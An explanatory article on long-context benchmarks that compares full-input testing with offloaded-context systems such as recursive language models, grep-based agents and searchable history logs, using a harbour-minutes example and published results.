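# Recursive language models and offloaded context: search shortcuts on long-context benchmarks

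## What changes in a long-context test when the text is kept outside the context window?

A long-context benchmark is a standard test of how well a large language model answers questions about a very long text, from a few thousand words up to several novels' worth. In the older form, the evaluator pastes the whole text into the model's input. Many current systems instead store the text in a file or a program variable, and the model writes short pieces of code to search it and reads only what the search returns. Coding agents such as Claude Code can work this way, and so do recursive language models, which can also pass pieces of the text to further model calls. Both forms of the test report the percentage of right answers, but the two percentages measure different things.

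### Tokens, windows and context rot

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) use a ratio of about 1.33 tokens per English word, which puts *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at about 753,000. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in and produce in one call. The instructions, the question, any documents, the earlier conversation and the answer all have to fit. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", separate from what the model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, enough for about a quarter of *War and Peace*, while GPT 5.6 Sol has a window of 1.05 million, enough for the whole novel.

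A model may use a text poorly even when it fits in the context window. Accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, which practitioners call context rot. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) documented this in 18 models, though Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications and so has some stake in the finding. In one experiment, each model answered questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, once from the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with the short version. In one example from the report, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although both dates were in the prompt.

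Losses vary widely in tests on later models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and reports a median drop of 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost nothing. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested another set of 26 models. The models' overall scores across lengths up to 1 million tokens were on average 24.3 per cent lower than their scores across lengths up to 128,000. The loss was 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5 per cent for GLM-4.7 in its non-reasoning mode. Some of this loss came from the test software cutting the middle out of any text too long for a model's window, not from context rot. The losses also depend on the task. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 between the two ranges, but it still scored 98 over the longer range at learning a task from examples in the prompt.

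Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) held the input length and the position of the target statement fixed and changed only the surrounding text. With neutral filler, a model of 1.5 billion parameters kept an accuracy of at least 0.96 at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the target's format, some of which gave a different value for the same item, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. This is one artificial task on small models, and Chroma recorded losses in much larger models when it added only irrelevant text. Still, the distinction matters for any system that searches, because a search removes neutral filler but returns rival statements along with the right one if they share its wording.

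### The sentence in the haystack

The simplest long-context benchmark hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023) is the best-known version. According to Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the original haystack was a collection of Paul Graham's essays, and the needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The evaluator varies the length of the text and the position of the sentence, then checks whether the model can still report the sentence.

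Kamradt's stated aim was to test "in-context retrieval ability". A high score across all lengths and depths was meant to show that a model could find and use a fact anywhere in a window of that size. Chroma points out that near-perfect scores encouraged the broader belief that models handle long inputs consistently well, although the test mostly rewards matching the words of the question to those of the needle.

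### One question, three set-ups

Suppose the text is eighty years of a harbour board's minutes, 500,000 tokens in all, or about two-thirds the length of *War and Peace*. An entry for March 1934 records that the engineer fitted a new lamp at Tarrow Point. An entry from 1931 records a resolution to fit one the following year, but the board didn't carry it out. The model has to answer the question "In what year did Tarrow Point get its new lamp?"

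In the full-input condition, the evaluator puts all 500,000 tokens of the minutes into the window in a single call, followed by the question. Nothing marks the relevant entry, so the model has to pick it out and avoid the resolution of 1931. If it answers 1934, and keeps succeeding when the evaluator moves the entry and tries other facts, that is decent evidence that it can use a 500,000-token context, at least to look up single facts. A model with a 200,000-token window cannot take this version of the test.

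The next set-up relies on compaction, which replaces a long working history with a short summary so that work can continue in a fresh context. Anthropic recommends it as the main way to manage long conversations and long-running agents, and it can also be used for reading. The software feeds in the minutes in portions of, say, 40,000 tokens. As the window fills, the model writes a summary, the software discards the original text, and reading continues from the summary and the next portion. At the end, the window holds the question, a page or two of summary and the last few years of minutes. Every word has passed through the window, but the 1934 entry survives only if each later summary kept it. The model would probably keep it if it had the question from the start, but when the question comes last, a routine lamp replacement is the kind of detail a summary leaves out.

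Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, criticise compaction because it assumes that some early details can safely be dropped. Belcak and colleagues view compaction much more favourably, but they concede the point with an example. An agent that repeatedly tosses a coin and must fit its record into fixed-length summaries will eventually be unable to report the result of some early toss. They add that the harness could simply save the full history to a file and let the agent look the toss up.

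That remedy is offloaded context: task text stored outside the context window, as a variable, file or log, and reached through code or tools. In the harbour example, the evaluator saves the minutes as a file. The model receives the question, the name and size of the file, and a list of commands it may use. It writes something like this:

`grep -n -i "tarrow point" minutes.txt`

The grep command runs a regex search, which finds text that matches a character pattern. This ordinary program scans all 500,000 tokens, and the model reads only the matching lines it prints. Suppose it prints five lines, about 200 tokens in total, including the 1931 resolution and the 1934 entry. The model still has to tell a plan from a completed job, and it may read a few surrounding lines to check. It then answers 1934 after reading about 0.04 per cent of the minutes.

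Belcak and colleagues ran a real test much like this one. Their harness (the software that supplies a model's prompt, tools, limits and stopping rule) gave the model a command line and a reading tool that returned at most 8,000 characters at a time. They prompted the model to search for the relevant passages and "read only what you need". They tested it on 125 needle questions, with texts from 16,000 to roughly 500,000 tokens, and got the following results.

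| Model | Full input | Offloaded text with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 80% | 100% |

GPT 5.6 Sol took in about 108,000 tokens per question with full input and about 1,600 with search. Part of Opus 4.5's shortfall in accuracy with full input may come from text that did not fit, since the longest texts were more than twice the size of its context window. Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to words shared by the questions and the needles, or to familiar synonyms.

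A regex search matches characters, not meaning, so it depends on shared wording between the question and the needle. Chroma cites an example from NoLiMa, a needle test that avoids such overlap. The question is which character has been to Helsinki, but the needle mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A search for "Helsinki" would miss it. The model would have to come up with the museum as a search term or read the text.

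### A claim about a model and a claim about a system

After a good result on the harbour minutes, an evaluator might claim that the model can use 500,000 tokens of context. That claim is about what happens inside one call when that much text is in the window, and only the full-input condition tests it directly. The evaluator might instead claim that the system, meaning the model together with its harness, can answer questions about a 500,000-token text. This second claim can be true however the system finds the answers.

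Belcak and colleagues also ran RULER, a set of thirteen artificial long-context tasks, on texts of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens while limiting the model's context to 16,000 tokens at any one time. Both models recovered over 95 per cent of the required answers. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole can handle those tasks at those lengths, but not that either model can use 500,000 tokens of context, because neither had more than 16,000 in context at once.

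Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, research questions about collections of 1,000 documents, with 6 to 11 million tokens per collection. When the documents were placed directly in the input, it scored zero because they did not fit. An agent that summarized the documents as it read, using a smaller model to write the summaries, scored 70.5 per cent, and a recursive language model scored 91.3 per cent. The 91.3 per cent score shows that the whole system is capable, but it does not measure how well GPT-5 reads a long input.

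A shortcut is a method that gets the scored answer without using the ability the score is said to measure. Whether a method is a shortcut therefore depends on what the score is claimed to show. If the score is supposed to show that the model can use 500,000 tokens of context, the grep command above is a shortcut, because it finds 1934 while almost all of the text stays outside the window. The same command is a sound method, and probably the one a good archivist would choose, if the claim is that the system can answer questions about the minutes. Neither case need involve cheating. Belcak and colleagues told their models to search, and they concluded that tasks with long inputs do not require long contexts. That is a claim about systems, and search can properly support it. People disagree about whether a benchmark should permit search, and much of the answer depends on what its score is supposed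 to show.

A model can also take shortcuts when the full text is in its context window. Matching words to find the needle is a shortcut if an evaluator treats the score as proof that the model understood the essays around the needle, as Chroma's criticism of the test implies.

Search was a good way to find the lamp, but it does not support every claim about a system. Suppose the question were instead how often the harbour board overruled its harbour master. Over eighty years, the clerks will have recorded this in dozens of ways, and many entries will not contain the word "overruled". A system that counts the lines with that word may get the right number by luck, so the count is a shortcut if the test is meant to show that the system can answer questions that depend on the whole text. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between needle tests, where the amount of relevant text stays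 the same as the input grows, and OOLONG, a benchmark whose answers depend on nearly every line.

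## How does a recursive language model process a prompt?

In a recursive language model, or RLM, the code that searches the offloaded text can also call models on parts of it. To count how often the board overruled its harbour master, the code could split the minutes by year and call a model on each year's minutes. Models would then process all 500,000 tokens, but each call would only have to handle a small part of them.

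Alex Zhang, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced recursive language models (RLMs) in an October 2025 blog post, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has since made RLMs a major research focus. Zhang and colleagues published a full paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. To its user, an RLM looks like an ordinary model because it takes in text and returns text. With the software library *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026), a programmer only has to replace a call to `llm.completion` with a call to `rlm.completion`.

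### The loop

Zhang and colleagues define the method in a few lines of pseudocode, which they label Algorithm 1. The work takes place in a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a programming session that runs code, keeps its variables and prints results. It goes as follows:

1. The harness starts the REPL and stores the whole prompt there as a variable.
2. The harness adds a function that lets code in the REPL call a model on any text the code supplies. A call launched this way is a sub-call.
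3. The root model, which receives the question and writes the code, gets a short description of the session: the length of the prompt, a brief extract from its beginning, and how to access the rest.
4. The root model writes a block of code.
5. The REPL runs the code, updates the variables and collects anything the code prints.
6. The harness adds the code to the root model's history, along with a shortened view of the printed output, such as its length and its opening.
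7. If the code has set a variable called `Final`, the harness returns the value of that variable as the answer. Otherwise the root model writes another block of code.

The opening description stays the same size whether the prompt has 10,000 tokens or 10 million. The harness also truncates printed output, so if the code prints the entire prompt, the root model sees only the beginning. Zhang and colleagues consider this truncation essential because it forces the root model to manage long text through variables and sub-calls instead of filling its context window. A different model can answer the sub-calls. In the paper's GPT-5 experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls, which kept costs down.

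### A short run

For the harbour question, a run might consist of three blocks of code. The variable `context` holds the minutes, and `llm_query` is the authors' name for the sub-call function.

```
# Block 1: check the size and layout of the text
print(len(context))
print(context[:500])

# Block 2: split the text, query each piece, store the replies
years = context.split("MINUTES FOR THE YEAR")[1:]
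found = []
for year in years:
    reply = llm_query("List every decision in which the board overruled "
                      "its harbour master, one per line, with the date. "
                      "If there are none, reply NONE.\n" + year)
    if reply.strip() != "NONE":
        found += reply.strip().splitlines()
print(len(found), found[:5])

# Block 3: combine the replies
merged = llm_query("Merge entries about the same decision. "
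                   "Keep one entry per line.\n" + "\n".join(found))
Final = len(merged.strip().splitlines())
```

The first block shows the root model that the text has about two million characters and that each year begins with a fixed heading. The second block cuts the text at those headings and makes eighty sub-calls, each on about 6,250 tokens. The replies go into the variable `found`, and the root model receives only the number of entries and the first five. In the third block, one more sub-call merges duplicates, such as a decision the clerk recorded in both December and January. Ordinary code then counts the lines.

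The root model could also have skipped the sub-calls and written `Final = context.count("overruled")`. This program is equally valid because Algorithm 1 stops as soon as `Final` has a value, regardless of how much of the text any model has read. The two programs differ in coverage, which is the share of the input text that entered any model call during a run. Coverage is nearly 100 per cent for the loop over the years and close to zero for the word count. Full coverage doesn't guarantee a right answer. A sub-call may miss an overruling that the clerk described tactfully, and a dispute that continues into the new year is split between two sub-calls and may look incomplete in both.

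### Where the prompt, the answer and the sub-calls live

Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with Algorithm 2, pseudocode for an agent with much the same parts. This agent can run code, search and call another model, but the authors describe its design choices as poor.

Algorithm 2 first puts the user's prompt in the model's context window, and the harness falls back on compaction once the history exceeds the limit. In an RLM, the root model has only a symbolic handle to the prompt, which is a name that code can use to refer to it. For example, `context[1000000:1010000]` selects 10,000 characters from the middle of the minutes, and the root model can pass them to a sub-call without seeing or copying them. Having the prompt in the context window is a weakness that an evaluator can remove from an ordinary agent by saving the text as a file, as in the grep example.

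An RLM can also build its answer in a variable and return the variable, whereas the agent in Algorithm 2 writes its final answer token by token, so the model's window limits the answer's length. In one run from the paper, the task came from OOLONG-Pairs, the authors' variant of OOLONG, in which the system must list every pair of users who meet some condition. The code built a list of 10,731 pairs, about 160,000 characters, and printed only the first five for the root model to check.

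The paper puts the most emphasis on where the sub-calls come from. In Algorithm 2, running code and calling a model are separate actions, and the code cannot call a model. The agent therefore has to write out each request itself, and each reply is added to its history. In an RLM, the sub-call is a function inside the REPL, so code can call it in a loop and store the replies without showing them to the root model.

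Coding agents have since adopted parts of this design. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) treat offloaded context, tools that work as functions in code, and calls to sub-agents as common features of current harnesses. They present the RLM as a design that combines these features, and argue that combining them gives each model call a short, familiar kind of input even when the whole task is long and new.

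### Sub-calls by the thousand, turns by the dozen

One OOLONG text in the paper contains 3,182 general-knowledge questions, one per line, and the system has to work out which of six categories each question belongs to. A single line of code can send every question to a model:

`labels = [llm_query("Which of the six categories fits? " + q) for q in questions]`

The root model writes one line of code, perhaps 30 tokens long, and the REPL runs it to make 3,182 sub-calls, one for each question. The same line would make three million sub-calls for a list of three million questions. If an agent had to write each request itself, at 40 tokens per request, it would produce about 127,000 tokens for the shorter list and have to read 3,182 replies. In practice, such an agent delegates a handful of tasks and stops.

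Zhang and colleagues write that an RLM can launch Ω(|P|) sub-calls, meaning the number of sub-calls can grow at least in proportion to the length of the prompt P. With nested loops, it can launch Ω(|P|²), enough to examine every pair of lines. For 3,182 lines, that would be about five million calls, which would be too expensive for most users, but the code can often avoid making them. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder, an open coding model from Alibaba, used sub-calls to classify 787 questions in batches of about 100. Ordinary code then formed the pairs from the stored categories.

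The root model's history still has to fit in its window. If the window holds K tokens and the harness keeps c tokens from each turn, the root model gets at most K/c turns. With GPT-5's 272,000-token window, a harness that keeps 4,000 tokens of code and output per turn allows 68 turns, and one that keeps 20,000 allows 13. The instructions also take up space, so the actual limits are slightly lower.

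This bound limits how many times the root model can look at results and decide what to do next, but not how much the sub-calls read. A single turn could start 100 sub-calls on 100,000 tokens each, covering 10 million tokens while adding only 4,000 to the root model's history. The root model itself can read at most 272,000 tokens over 68 turns of 4,000 tokens each. One collection of documents in the paper's recorded runs has 8.3 million tokens, so the root model could read at most about 3 per cent of it. The system has to pass the rest to sub-calls, search it with code or leave it unread.

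Zhang and colleagues don't consider the bound fundamental, since the harness could move the root model's history into a variable as well. Their library also has an option to compact that history. Compaction loses detail, which they criticise in other systems, but here the loss affects only the record of the work, because the prompt stays whole in its variable.

### What the system prompt asks for

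In Algorithm 1, the root model alone chooses what code to write. The authors steer that choice through the system prompt, the instructions the root model receives before it starts. They used the same instructions for every task, with small changes for each model.

The version for GPT-5 gives the total length of the context and the lengths of the pieces it comes in. It explains the `context` variable, the `llm_query` function and the truncated output. The model is "strongly encouraged" to use the REPL and its sub-calls "as much as possible", and is told to "explicitly look through the entire context" before it answers. The authors suggest that it inspect the text, choose a way to divide it, query a model on each piece, save the replies and query a model again to combine them. Each sub-call can take about 500,000 characters, and the authors encourage the model to use that space, for example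 by putting ten documents in each sub-call.

Several short programs illustrate the procedure. One goes through a book section by section and carries notes forward, another divides a list of documents into ten parts, and a third summarizes a text under each of its headings. All of them send text to sub-calls, and none searches for a keyword. A separate version for the RLM without sub-calls has a keyword search as its main example. The search picks out the pieces that contain "magic" or "number" and prints the first 500 characters of each. That version also includes an instruction to look through the entire context, though the example shows how to avoid doing so.

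Zhang and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt for GPT-5 on OOLONG and found that including sample runs greatly improved both the score and the model's first attempt at dividing the task, even when the samples were unrelated to the task. The system often recovers from a poor first attempt, but a good one makes success more likely. An RLM's score therefore depends partly on its instructions.

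Instructions that suit one model can work badly for another. The authors wrote their instructions for GPT-5, and when they gave the same text to Qwen3-Coder, it tried to use a sub-call for everything and made thousands of them on basic tasks. They added a warning that `llm_query` "incurs high runtime costs" and advised the model to put around 200,000 characters into each call. Their example, which splits 1,000 lines into 200 calls of five lines each, falls well short of that size unless the lines are extremely long. Qwen3-Coder still averaged about 500 sub-calls in its correct runs on OOLONG, while GPT-5 needed only around ten per task in the sample runs.

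The root model is instructed to read everything, but no step in Algorithm 1 checks whether it does, and the harness accepts its answer either way. An evaluator who wants to know what a system read has to look at the record of the run. The library can save one, including every block of code and every sub-call, but the user has to turn this on.

### Recursion depth

Recursion depth is how many levels of sub-calls the harness allows. At depth 0, the root model can write code but cannot make sub-calls, so it can read only what its code prints. At depth 1, a sub-call is a plain model call, in which the called model receives a piece of text with a question and replies once, without a REPL of its own.

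From depth 2, the root model has a second function, `rlm_query`, that starts a complete RLM on a piece of the text. This inner RLM has its own REPL, writes its own code and makes its own sub-calls. The authors recommend it for pieces that need further dividing or several steps of work, and they warn the model that it is slower and more expensive. At the maximum depth, `rlm_query` falls back to a plain call. Before the RLM, *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) described a REPL that could start child REPLs for sub-tasks that shared no variables with their parent.

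Most of the paper's experiments use depth 1, where an RLM never calls another RLM, so the usual configuration is less recursive than the name suggests. Zhang and colleagues chose depth 1 again in the 2026 follow-up. They reasoned that it allows a direct comparison with coding agents that use sub-agents, and that it is as expressive as greater depths. The second reason is plausible, since the root model's code can divide a piece again and loop over the parts. But depth 1 leaves all the planning to the root model. A plain sub-call that receives a badly chosen piece cannot run code to search or divide it.

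### Faults in practice

Zhang and colleagues' appendix on negative results lists what went wrong, including some ordinary engineering faults. Their first implementation made blocking calls, so each sub-call had to finish before the next could start. In one recorded run, a block of code with two sub-calls took 6.3 seconds. At that pace, one sub-call for each of the 3,182 OOLONG questions would take nearly three hours. The current library can run batches of sub-calls in parallel, up to a user-set limit, which should remove most of the delay.

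By default, the library also runs the model's code on the user's own machine, in the same process as the RLM. Its developers consider this reasonable for simple benchmarking but advise against it in production, particularly where a malicious user could influence the prompt. The library supports several isolated environments for such cases.

In Algorithm 1, the loop stops when code sets the variable `Final`, but the implementation behind the main experiments used a different signal. The root model had to write either `FINAL(...)` around an answer or `FINAL_VAR(...)` around a variable name in its reply, outside the code. With `FINAL(...)`, the root model has to write out the answer itself, so it loses the advantage of building a long answer in a variable. Both options require the model to distinguish its answer from its working notes, and models sometimes marked a plan as the final answer.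 The authors added minor safeguards but still called the mechanism brittle.

While collecting Qwen3-Coder's runs to train a smaller model, they found that Qwen3-Coder misused `FINAL` in 16 per cent of turns and `FINAL_VAR` in 13 per cent. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, it classified the questions, formed the pairs and stored the finished list in a variable early on. It tried to return the list with `FINAL_VAR`, but the harness did not accept it. The model then repeated the classification several times, with new sub-calls each time. When the harness finally prompted it for an answer, the root model wrote out a new list instead of returning the stored one, and the new list was wrong. A benchmark would record this run as a failure on a long text, although the trouble began after the model had finished reading. In a later experiment in the same paper, they had the root model write its answer to a file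 and scored only the file.

Some models also make poor root models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, struggled because it could not write good enough code, at least before the authors trained it for the role. Their instructions may have added to the problem, since they equate the model's limit of 32,000 tokens with about 100,000 characters in one place and about 24,000 in another. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that reasons at length before it replies, sometimes used up its output tokens on reasoning before it had produced an answer.

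Even Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, including in runs that ended correctly. A root model can often fix such an error on its next turn because the REPL prints the error message. At greater recursion depths, the sub-calls must also write working code, and each can fail in the same way.

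## How do other systems search text they have not read?

Many systems that offload text are simpler than an RLM. They make no sub-calls, so a single model does all the reading, and it sees only what its commands print. Some search the documents that come with a question, some search a large collection, and some search a log of the agent's own earlier work.

### Searching the documents that come with a question

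Belcak and colleagues adapted mini-agent, their harness for long inputs, from mini-swe-agent, a small harness for software repair. The model writes one shell command at a time. The harness runs each command and adds the command and its output to the conversation before the model writes the next. The long text stays in plain text files, and the opening message describes these files without including their contents.

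The model mostly uses standard commands such as grep, head and tail. The harness adds four of its own: `doc-stats` reports a document's size, `docs-list` lists the files, `doc-read` prints a passage of up to 8,000 characters, and `doc-syn` suggests variants of a search term. `doc-read` also prints the command for the next passage, so the model could read a document from beginning to end, but its instructions are to read only what it needs. If the conversation grows too long, compaction carries exact values and their locations into a fresh context.

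One recorded run comes from AA-LCR, a benchmark of 100 questions about sets of real documents that average about 100,000 tokens. The question asks for industries ranked by consumer-related infringements over three decades, leaving out broadcasting. The four documents contain about 404,000 characters, which would take at least 51 full-sized reads. The model narrowed its search to one report and looked for this pattern, in which each vertical bar means "or":

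`consumer infringements|consumer-related|infringement notices|enforceable undertakings|Broadcasting`

Two of the matching lines contained numbers. Line 259 included a count of 12 infringement notices and undertakings but ended before the name of the industry. Line 267 listed 10 contraventions for a single broadcasting firm. After further checks, the model printed lines 245 to 272 of the report's 657 lines. In this passage, the 12 are for the airline industry, over 30 years, and the figure for accommodation is 4. The sentence about accommodation contains none of the phrases in the pattern above, so that search alone would have missed it.

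In the same command, the model searched the report for three sentence patterns, including "only" followed by a number and "infringements". It was probably checking for other industries whose counts were worded the same way. The search could still miss an industry whose count was worded differently, and the output would not show the omission.

Two other runs are similar. In one, the model had to translate a sentence from Kalamang using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence and read a 36-line passage out of some 19,000 lines. In the other, it had to work out which of three papers cited which. It searched two of them for the name of the third, found it in a reference list, and read the first 1,000 characters of the citing paper to confirm its title. Belcak and colleagues present these runs as illustrations, not as estimates of how much the model typically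 reads. Across AA-LCR, though, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84 per cent with the method and 65 per cent with full input.

### Searching a large collection

The usual way to search a collection of 100,000 documents is embedding retrieval. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model converts each query the same way, and the system returns the few documents whose lists are closest to the query's. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces embedding retrieval with an agent that searches the raw files using shell commands, a method it calls direct corpus interaction (DCI). The minimal agent has two tools, one to run shell commands and one to read files. A stronger version uses Claude Code with both web access and sub-agents turned off.

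The main test of DCI was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions about a fixed collection of roughly 100,000 documents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, DCI scored 80.0 per cent and an agent with an embedding retriever scored 69.0 per cent. The whole set cost $1,016 to run with DCI and $1,440 with the retriever. The two agents ran in different harnesses, so DCI's harness, Claude Code, may account for some of the 11-point difference. A smaller comparison suggests that it doesn't account for all of it. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 61 per cent in the minimal harness with only grep and file reading, 73 per cent with the full set of shell commands, and 45 per cent with the embedding retriever.

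DCI's higher accuracy did not come from finding more of the relevant documents. In the main test, DCI alone answered 176 questions correctly, and the retrieval agent alone answered 76. The retrieval agent had found at least one relevant document for 142 of those 176 questions, and every relevant document for 59. In the smaller comparison, the DCI agent with the full shell found an average of 28 per cent of the relevant documents per question, against 57 per cent for the embedding retriever.

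Li and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call localization, meaning how far an agent narrows a document down to a small excerpt. They divide a document into segments of equal length and score an excerpt as

1 − log *a* / log *b*

where *a* is the number of segments in the excerpt and *b* the number in the document. A one-segment excerpt from a 100-segment document scores 1, and a ten-segment excerpt scores 0.5. They take the best excerpt from each relevant document and average the results. On a scale of 0 to 100, DCI scored 48.4 and the embedding retriever 21.7. The formula considers only size, so a short but useless excerpt scores as well as the decisive sentence. It shows that the agent read in small pieces, but not that they were the right ones.

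A correct answer does not prove that an agent read the relevant documents. In the smaller comparison, the full-shell DCI agent answered 73 of the 100 questions correctly but found a relevant document for only 70, so it answered at least three correctly without finding any document on the benchmark's list of evidence. Other documents may have contained the same facts, or the model may have guessed or remembered the answers.

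DCI also performs worse on larger collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated web pages, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5 per cent.

### Putting the likely files first

A regex search treats every file alike. In the harbour minutes, a search for "lamp" might return hundreds of lines about paraffin deliveries, and if the harness shows only the first thirty, they may not mention the new lamp at Tarrow Point. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) addresses this problem with an agent called RARG (Relevance-Aware RipGrep). Ripgrep is a fast search tool similar to grep.

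RARG keeps the regex search but uses embeddings to decide where it starts:

1. The model sends the question to an embedding retriever, which ranks the collection and writes the paths of up to 10,000 documents to a file, most relevant first.
2. The model writes a ripgrep command, and the harness makes ripgrep go through the listed files in order. Ripgrep normally scans many files at once, which would scramble the ranking.
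3. The search stops after a fixed number of matches, 30 in the BrowseComp-Plus tests, so the matches come from the most promising documents.

The fullest version, RARG++, adds ten relevant paragraphs as a starting point for the model. It also collects up to 500 matches from each search, ranks them by their similarity to the question and search terms together, and shows the model the best 30, so a useful line in a low-ranked document may still reach it.

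With GPT-5.4 mini on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, RARG++ scored 84 per cent with an average of 23.9 tool calls, and DCI scored 78 per cent with 99.1. The difference in accuracy is small, at six questions, but the reduction in tool calls is much larger. Most of that reduction came with file ordering alone, which scored 80 per cent with 29.8 calls. The DCI figures come from an earlier paper, and RARG also has different limits on output and compaction, so the ordering may not account for all of the improvement.

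RARG still depends on matching characters. When its developers expanded the collection to a million documents with long web pages, RARG++'s score fell to 79 per cent. The ranked lists still contained about 95 per cent of the relevant documents, but ripgrep reached far fewer of them because the long pages produced many accidental matches. Other researchers have tried to improve the searcher instead. GrepSeek, for example, trains a small model to search by matching characters.

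### Searching the agent's own past

An agent that works for long enough produces a long text of commands, outputs and notes. Belcak and colleagues suggested keeping the full history in a searchable file, so that the agent can recover details lost in compaction. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) built and tested such a system, GREPMEM, in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*.

The harness copies every message, command and output word for word into a plain text log. When the context nears its limit (about 29,000 tokens in the tests), the model writes a summary and continues from the task and that summary. From then on, it can also run regex searches over the log with a tool, `grep_history`. The tool returns ten matches at a time by default, each with a line of surrounding text, or it can return only a count of the matching lines.

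In an example from the paper, an agent tries to identify a Georgian composer. Its summary names a candidate but lists the birth year as still to be verified. A search for the document's number or for "born in 19" followed by two digits returns the original line, which gives the composer's birth as 1931 in Tbilisi. Unlike the mini-agent, a GREPMEM agent may have had every word of the searched text in its context window at some point. Coverage can therefore be 100 per cent even when the agent finds the answer by searching text that is no longer in its context window.

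Yang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately with each of several ways of managing its history. In "masking", the harness replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder. The main results after training, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Summaries only | Masking | GREPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench, exact values | 13.9 | 20.7 | 97.4 |
| ContextBench, service logs | 6.6 | 6.6 | 95.3 |
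| Three research questions per session | 38.1 | 34.8 | 46.9 |
| AMA-Bench, records of other agents' work | 45.2 | 44.9 | 46.1 |

In ContextBench, the model receives a stream of up to 968,000 tokens of records or log lines before it sees the questions. The answers are exact values, particular entries or counts, and a summary can hardly preserve so many of them. GREPMEM's advantage here is very large, and it was already large before training. The result for research sessions is less certain, because summaries alone scored higher before training (45.2 per cent, against 40.9 for GREPMEM) and their score dropped by almost five points between the last two checks during training. On AMA-Bench, many questions are about causes and changes of state, which summaries can retain. GREPMEM used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries there and gained less than a point.

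### What each method misses

These systems combine three basic ways of getting at a long text. Each has a typical blind spot, which the harbour minutes can illustrate.

| Method | How text reaches the model | What it tends to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex search | It matches a character pattern | Paraphrase | The board "saw no reason to follow the harbour master's advice", and the search was for "overruled" |
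| Embedding retrieval | It is close in meaning to the query | Exact strings | Mooring licence 4417, among hundreds of near-identical licence entries |
| Sequential reading | It comes next in the text | Scattered evidence | A loan in the third year and its repayment in the sixtieth |

In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), Sen, Kasturi and colleagues compared the first two methods on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight into the context, grep beat embedding retrieval in all ten combinations of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the harness wrote the results to a file for the model to open, embedding retrieval won in five of the ten. GPT-5.4's grep score in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1 to 55.2 per cent when results went to a file, although the search was the same.

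Sen and colleagues suggest that grep did well because many of the answers depended on exact dates, counts and phrases. Embedding retrieval can match a paraphrase, but it also returns passages on the same topic that don't contain the answer. This explanation is reasonable but unproven, because their results don't separate out which passages each search returned. The comparison has other weaknesses. Their custom harness opened its runs with fifteen embedding-retrieval results, apparently even when the agent could afterwards use only grep. The result also reversed in a second experiment, where Claude Opus 4.6 in that harness scored 89.7 per cent with grep and 92.2 with embedding retrieval on the complete histories. Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep is better in general.

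An agent can reduce the paraphrase problem by trying synonyms, which is the purpose of `doc-syn`, but it must think of the right ones. If a search returns nothing, the fact may be absent or the clerk may have worded it differently. Regex search can find scattered evidence if the wording is uniform, as GREPMEM's success at counting log entries shows.

Sequential reading needs no search term, so it can catch relevant passages however they are worded, but a model with a small window must discard early passages before it reads the later ones that make them relevant. The ContextBench scores for summaries and masking show how severe this loss can be when the questions come last. An RLM that loops over the whole text avoids part of the problem, because its code can store the full reply from every sub-call. But if the third year and the sixtieth go to separate sub-calls, the root model has to connect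 the loan with its repayment from the replies, which it can do only if both replies include the relevant entries.

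## How much do benchmark scores change when the text is offloaded?

Two papers compare offloaded context with full input. Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs and coding agents on four benchmarks, and Belcak and colleagues tested their search harness on seven. Most scores rose when the text moved out of the model's context window, in one case from 0 to 94 per cent. However, many of the largest gains came on texts that were too long for the window, so the comparison was unfair to full input. On texts that fit, the gains were usually smaller and some could be due to chance.

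### RLMs and coding agents on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues first gave GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder the whole prompt directly, then ran each model as an RLM with recursion depth 1. They also ran two coding agents, once with the text in the opening prompt and once with it in a file. OpenCode, an open-source agent, used the same two models. Claude Code is built around Anthropic's models, so it used Claude Opus 4.1.

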